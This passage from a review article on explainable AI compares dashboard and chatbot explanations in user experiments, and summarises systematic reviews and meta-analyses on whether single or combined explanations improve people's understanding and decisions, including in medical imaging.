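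A designer therefore can't simply pick the pair with the highest gain, and the framework does not specify how much overlap is best. It also has no standard way to measure the information in a heatmap or a sentence, which depends partly on what the reader can understand. Xuan and colleagues have not tested the pairs on users, but they plan to compare the pairs with plain statements of what each explanation leaves out.

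### A dashboard against a conversation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested explanations given on request with a much larger sample of 306 people. Participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about seven of the ten.

One group received only the advice. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation on separate tabs: the general effect of a feature, the importance of each feature, a counterfactual, a tool for trying out other values, and the path through a decision tree. Two more groups received the same five explanations by choosing from fixed questions in a chatbot. One of these chatbots also referred to the features participants had named as most important to their own decision. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, a 2023 model,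 which fetched and described the explanations.

As in Spitzer and colleagues' bird experiment, the rates for switching to correct advice and resisting wrong advice include only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Fixed chat | Fixed chat with own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
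| Resisted wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time in study (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and none reached the 70 percent that people would have scored by accepting all the advice. But all four groups with explanations resisted wrong advice significantly less often than the group without explanations, and the GPT-4 group did so significantly less often than the dashboard group. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions, so the individual rates are rough, but the drop from 57 percent is large.

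Understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two fixed chatbots, whether He and colleagues measured it by ratings or by a more objective score. This main comparison does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational interface can improve understanding. The GPT-4 group scored significantly lower on the more objective measure than the dashboard group and both fixed-chatbot groups.

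To calculate that score, the researchers compared the three features participants listed as most important with the ranking in the feature-importance explanation. The top feature earns 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1. In the usual form of this measure, the score for a list with points r₁, r₂ and r₃ is

(r₁ + r₂/1.585 + r₃/2) / 21.8

A perfect list scores 1, and three features picked at random would still average about 0.59. The bigger problem is that participants were listing what had influenced their own decision, so someone who understood the AI but disagreed with it would lose points. As in Delaunay's experiment, a participant could also score well by copying the explanation. The GPT-4 group may have scored lower because they opened that explanation less often or because they read about it in prose instead of studying the chart.

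He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after the other four, outside their original plan, so differences in recruitment may also have affected its results. They suspect that fluent conversation strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth. Consistent with this, people who rated their understanding higher tended to resist wrong advice less often.

Every group with explanations could use all five, so the experiment compares ways of delivering a combined explanation and cannot show whether all five together are better than the best single explanation. It also shows that letting people choose among them is not enough to prevent over-reliance.

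### Testing what people keep from a conversation

A chatbot can help people find an answer without teaching them anything they remember later. *SimXAI* and *Explanation Navigator*, two studies of chatbots that explain AI systems, handle this differently. In *SimXAI* (2026), 30 laypeople answered questions about a diabetes model while using two chatbots, one of them an older tool called TalkToModel. Some questions took several turns. The accuracy of the answers measures how well people can get information from each chatbot, which matters to anyone who will always have it available.

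In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants lost access to the chatbot before the main test and answered questions about two applicants they had not seen before, so correct answers depended on what they had understood. The experiment also included participants who received an explanation without a chatbot, so it can measure what guidance adds to a single explanation.

*Conversational Explanations* (2025) gave people without AI expertise the same test of objective understanding before and after they either discussed a static explanation or read about it. The reading group helps show how much of any improvement comes from practice or extra time with the material.

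People may also learn from having to explain things themselves. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), language models explained set topics to people, who then judged 14 statements. The results suggest that people understood more when the model had instructions to involve them actively. Participants who offered more explanations of their own also tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.16. This means that, ignoring ties, the participant who explained more in a randomly chosen pair had the higher score about 58 percent of the time.

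The correlation does not show that explaining helped, because people who already understand a topic find it easier to explain. The test also covered the topics, not an AI system's outputs. In a similar experiment with a classifier, researchers could ask half the users to explain its last output before they see the next explanation, then ask all users to predict its output on new cases.

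## Systematic reviews and meta-analyses

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest gain from a second explanation. Reviewers can partly make up for this by bringing many studies together. In a systematic review, they search databases by fixed rules and sort the studies into common categories. In a meta-analysis, they also convert the results to one scale and average them, giving more weight to more precise results. Either method can show whether combined explanations help only if the reviewers recorded which groups saw a combination.

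### How reviews classify combinations

Rong and colleagues sorted the explanations in the 97 papers they reviewed into five categories: feature-based, example-based, counterfactual, concept-based and other. They had no category for combinations, so a paper that tested three formats separately can be classified the same way as one that showed all three at once.

Their table of results has a similar ambiguity. The entry "counterfactuals+cues" appears to refer to Zhang and Lim's emotion experiment, where people saw both together, but "counterfactuals+feature importance" seems to refer to two separate groups in an experiment by Wang and Yin. The table also omits Zhang and Lim's largest combination, which added a heatmap and brought no significant improvement. For Feng and Boyd-Graber's quiz experiment, it leaves out the combinations and lists the best single format for experts and for novices,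 apparently swapped.

In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ma (2024) surveys research up to May 2022 and treats the kind of explanation and its modality (text, graphics or sound) as separate design choices. Ma found only a few studies of modality, including one by Szymanski and colleagues that compared textual, visual and hybrid explanations. Ma called for research on how and when to combine modalities.

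Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles, 85 of which described the design of their explanations. Many of these designs used two modalities, most often graphics with text, though Zhang and colleagues give no total. Among the rarer modalities, three articles used video and one used speech.

Even a full count of modalities would not show how often explanations are combined. A bar chart with a caption uses graphics and text but may contain only one feature attribution. A heatmap next to an edited X-ray combines two kinds of explanation, but both are graphics.

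The same survey shows that researchers rarely measured understanding. Of the 126 measurements of explanations it lists, 113 were subjective and 13 recorded behaviour such as clicks and reading time. Simulatability appeared twice, and the sample question only asks people whether they believe they could give an explanation like the system's. The list has no entry for accuracy on users' own tasks, so it probably understates how often researchers tested people.

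Most of the studies were also small. Of the 121 user studies in these articles, 81 had fewer than 100 participants. A four-group experiment of that size would average fewer than 25 people per group.

### Conflicting results on understanding

Of the papers Rong and colleagues reviewed, 25 tested objective understanding and 22 collected ratings of understanding. Fewer compared giving an explanation with giving none, and the table below shows how many they list.

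| Measure | Explanations helped | Mixed results within the paper | No improvement, or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rated understanding | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The objective results conflict even for a single format, heatmaps. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that heatmaps improved understanding, but another study found no significant benefit from Grad-CAM heatmaps when the system answered questions about images. In a third study, heatmaps helped people detect a model's biases but did not help them predict its failures.

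Results for counterfactuals conflict too. Wang and Yin found that they improved understanding, whereas Sixt and colleagues found them no better than a baseline of example images for each class. Those images are themselves an explanation, so the two experiments tested different things and both results could be right. Ma also notes that even meaningless numbers presented as an explanation can make people trust a system too much, so some researchers use random explanations as a control. An experiment on combinations could do the same by giving one group a useful explanation and a random one.

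Whether a study finds differences also depends on how it tests understanding. Arora and colleagues found differences when people had to edit an input to change the output, but not when they only had to predict it.

Counting papers this way treats every non-significant result as a failure, which is misleading when studies are small. Suppose an explanation improves scores by 0.37 standard deviations, the average effect of Mayer's design principles. An experiment with 30 people per group would find a significant difference only about 30 percent of the time. The other 70 percent or so of such experiments would appear in the last column, even though the explanation works.

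A few of the findings concern combinations. Radensky and colleagues studied a recommendation system and found that explaining both single recommendations and the system as a whole led to higher perceived understanding than either explanation alone. Schoeffer and colleagues found that feature importance scores, counterfactuals, or both increased perceived fairness. Another study used an objective test and found that a mix of three techniques made people worse at predicting the model's output. These studies used different explanations and measures, so their results do not contradict one another, but together they do not establish whether combining explanations improves understanding.

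Rong and colleagues also report an experiment by Chromik and colleagues on the illusion of explanatory depth. People consistently rated their understanding of a model lower once they had to apply it. This is a reason to give less weight to the more favourable second row of the table.

### Medical imaging

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) covers 51 studies published up to November 2025. Of these, 37 (72.5 percent) used heatmaps or other feature attributions, 11 used examples or counterfactuals, and 6 used concepts. The categories overlap because some studies tested several kinds. The review has no category for text or for combinations, and it does not cite Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment or the melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues, which are the most direct clinical evidence on combining text with marked regions.

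The reviewers recorded the direction of each result for studies with a dedicated measure.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Over-reliance and safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The encouraging results in the second row partly reflect the benefit of AI advice. For example, the reviewers cite as positive a result from an experiment by Jin, Fatehi and Hamarneh, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with its prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap accounted for 0.8 of the 6 percentage-point gain, which was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that doctors changed because of the explanation, 31 percent were wrong.

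Results also look less favourable in the more rigorous studies. The reviewers rated about 60 percent of the studies as having a high risk of bias, including every study with fewer than ten clinicians, and only eight as having a low risk. Three of those eight tested whether marking regions of an image changes diagnoses, and none found a benefit:

- The neurosurgeons gained nothing significant from heatmaps beyond the AI's prediction.
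- In an emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses when the AI's output came with Grad-CAM heatmaps.
- In a breast cancer experiment by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

The breast cancer experiment is the most relevant to combined explanations. The simplest version gave only the AI's output, and later versions added confidence scores, maps of the tumour's location, and then maps with confidence. Clinicians rated the system as harder to understand with these additions, which did not affect trust. But the versions differed in content as well as in the number of parts, so the experiment cannot show which addition made the system harder to understand.

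In another experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested a combination directly, collecting 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The reviewers left this experiment out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand.

The reviewers consider examples and concepts more promising than heatmaps. In one study they included, seeing similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 clinicians from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. In another, ten clinicians made better decisions when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Their main evidence, however, is the pneumonia experiment by Mertes and colleagues. They count all 118 participants as clinicians, although only eight reported experience in health care, so the experiment is weak evidence about doctors.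 None of these studies shows that examples would add anything to a heatmap or a written explanation.

The reviewers decided against a meta-analysis because the studies differed too much in their images, specialties, explanations and outcomes.

### Pooled effects on decisions

Researchers have been able to average results for simpler tasks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covers nine articles, selected from 393 records. Each study had to use a classification task, measure accuracy, and have separate groups of participants for each condition. The effects below are in standard deviations.

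| Comparison | Basis | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Heterogeneity (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice, against no AI | 33 comparisons, 5,083 people | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | 85% |
| Explained AI advice, against advice alone | 11 comparisons, 999 observations | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | 57% |

AI advice with explanations clearly helped people compared with no AI, but adding explanations made no significant difference compared with advice alone. A single experiment would need about 3,200 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.07.

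Heterogeneity is the variation between results that chance does not account for. Reviewers calculate it from Q, a weighted sum of the squared distances between each result and the average. If all studies measured the same true effect, Q would be close to its degrees of freedom, df, which is the number of comparisons minus one. The share of the variation beyond chance is

I² = (Q − df) / Q

For explained advice against advice alone, Q was 23.24 and df was 10, which gives 57 percent.

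The average therefore conceals real differences between experiments. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new experiment would probably lie:

μ ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

Here μ is the average effect, τ² is the variance of the true effects, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. The interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so an explanation in a new setting could do considerable harm or good, and a developer can tell little from the average of 0.07 about which to expect.

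Schemmer and colleagues found larger benefits for text data than for tabular data, but did not compare kinds of explanation. The studies they pooled used rules, examples, highlighted words and confidence scores, sometimes in combination. In one article, some participants saw highlighted words with the predicted label, others also received guidelines, and a third group received all of this plus the model's accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues counted each version as one more explanation in their average.

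*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers a larger pool of 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations again performed better than people without AI (4,589 participants), and slightly better than people given AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger effects, so even the small gain may be an overestimate.

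Haag also compared three kinds of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples) and found no significant difference between their effects. The kind may still matter for particular tasks. Haag uses cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information matches the task. If a heatmap helps in one task and hinders in another, an average over both could show no effect. The categories are also broad. Haag placed anchors among the counterfactuals, although an anchor gives the conditions under which the output stays the same.

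A much larger analysis suggests that most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice itself. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools 1,955 effects of working with AI, with or without explanations, and finds that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, close to the 0.59 for explained advice. But across 171 effects, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Heterogeneity was about 93 percent in both analyses.

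### Why combinations are hard to pool

None of these meta-analyses contains a combination gain, because they compare an explanation with no explanation. They also measure decisions, not understanding.

Schemmer and colleagues excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions. That rule would remove much of the best evidence on combined explanations, including the chest X-ray and quiz experiments, which are among the few that tested formats both alone and together.

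An average of the remaining studies may not describe any of them. In Mertes and colleagues' two experiments with alterfactuals, the gain from combining explanations was −1.24 standard deviations for relevance ratings and +0.18 for predictions. The usual random-effects method gives an average of about −0.5, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.9 and a heterogeneity of 88 percent. If results differ this much within one research group, an average across different formats, tasks and measures would be even harder to interpret.

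Publication bias could distort the average further. With ten people per group, a difference must be at least 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant results, every published experiment of that size would report a large effect, even if the true effect were close to zero. Researchers who test several combinations of explanations can also bias the average by emphasising the one that worked.

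There are enough studies to pool results comparing AI advice with explanations to no AI, and to AI advice alone. Haag's analysis also allows a rough comparison of three explanation formats, each used alone. For heatmaps with text, the chest X-ray experiment provides an estimate based on decisions, but Wagner and Schlippe's survey of doctors provides ratings, which reviewers cannot sensibly average with accuracies. The two estimates for reward bars with outcome videos come from the same research group and the same simulated highway.

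Reviewers could make better use of incomplete experiments by recording the parts that each group saw. For heatmaps and sentences, they could then fit

score = b₀ + b₁H + b₂S + b₃HS

where H is 1 if the group saw a heatmap and S is 1 if it saw a sentence. The coefficient b₃ is the interaction effect, and the combination gain is b₃ plus the smaller of b₁ and b₂. Park and colleagues had no heatmap-only group, and Naiseh and colleagues had no narrative-only group, but together the two studies cover all the conditions that this model needs. The calculation assumes that a heatmap has the same effect in both tasks. The heterogeneity in the existing meta-analyses makes that assumption doubtful, so an experiment that includes all four groups would still provide better evidence.
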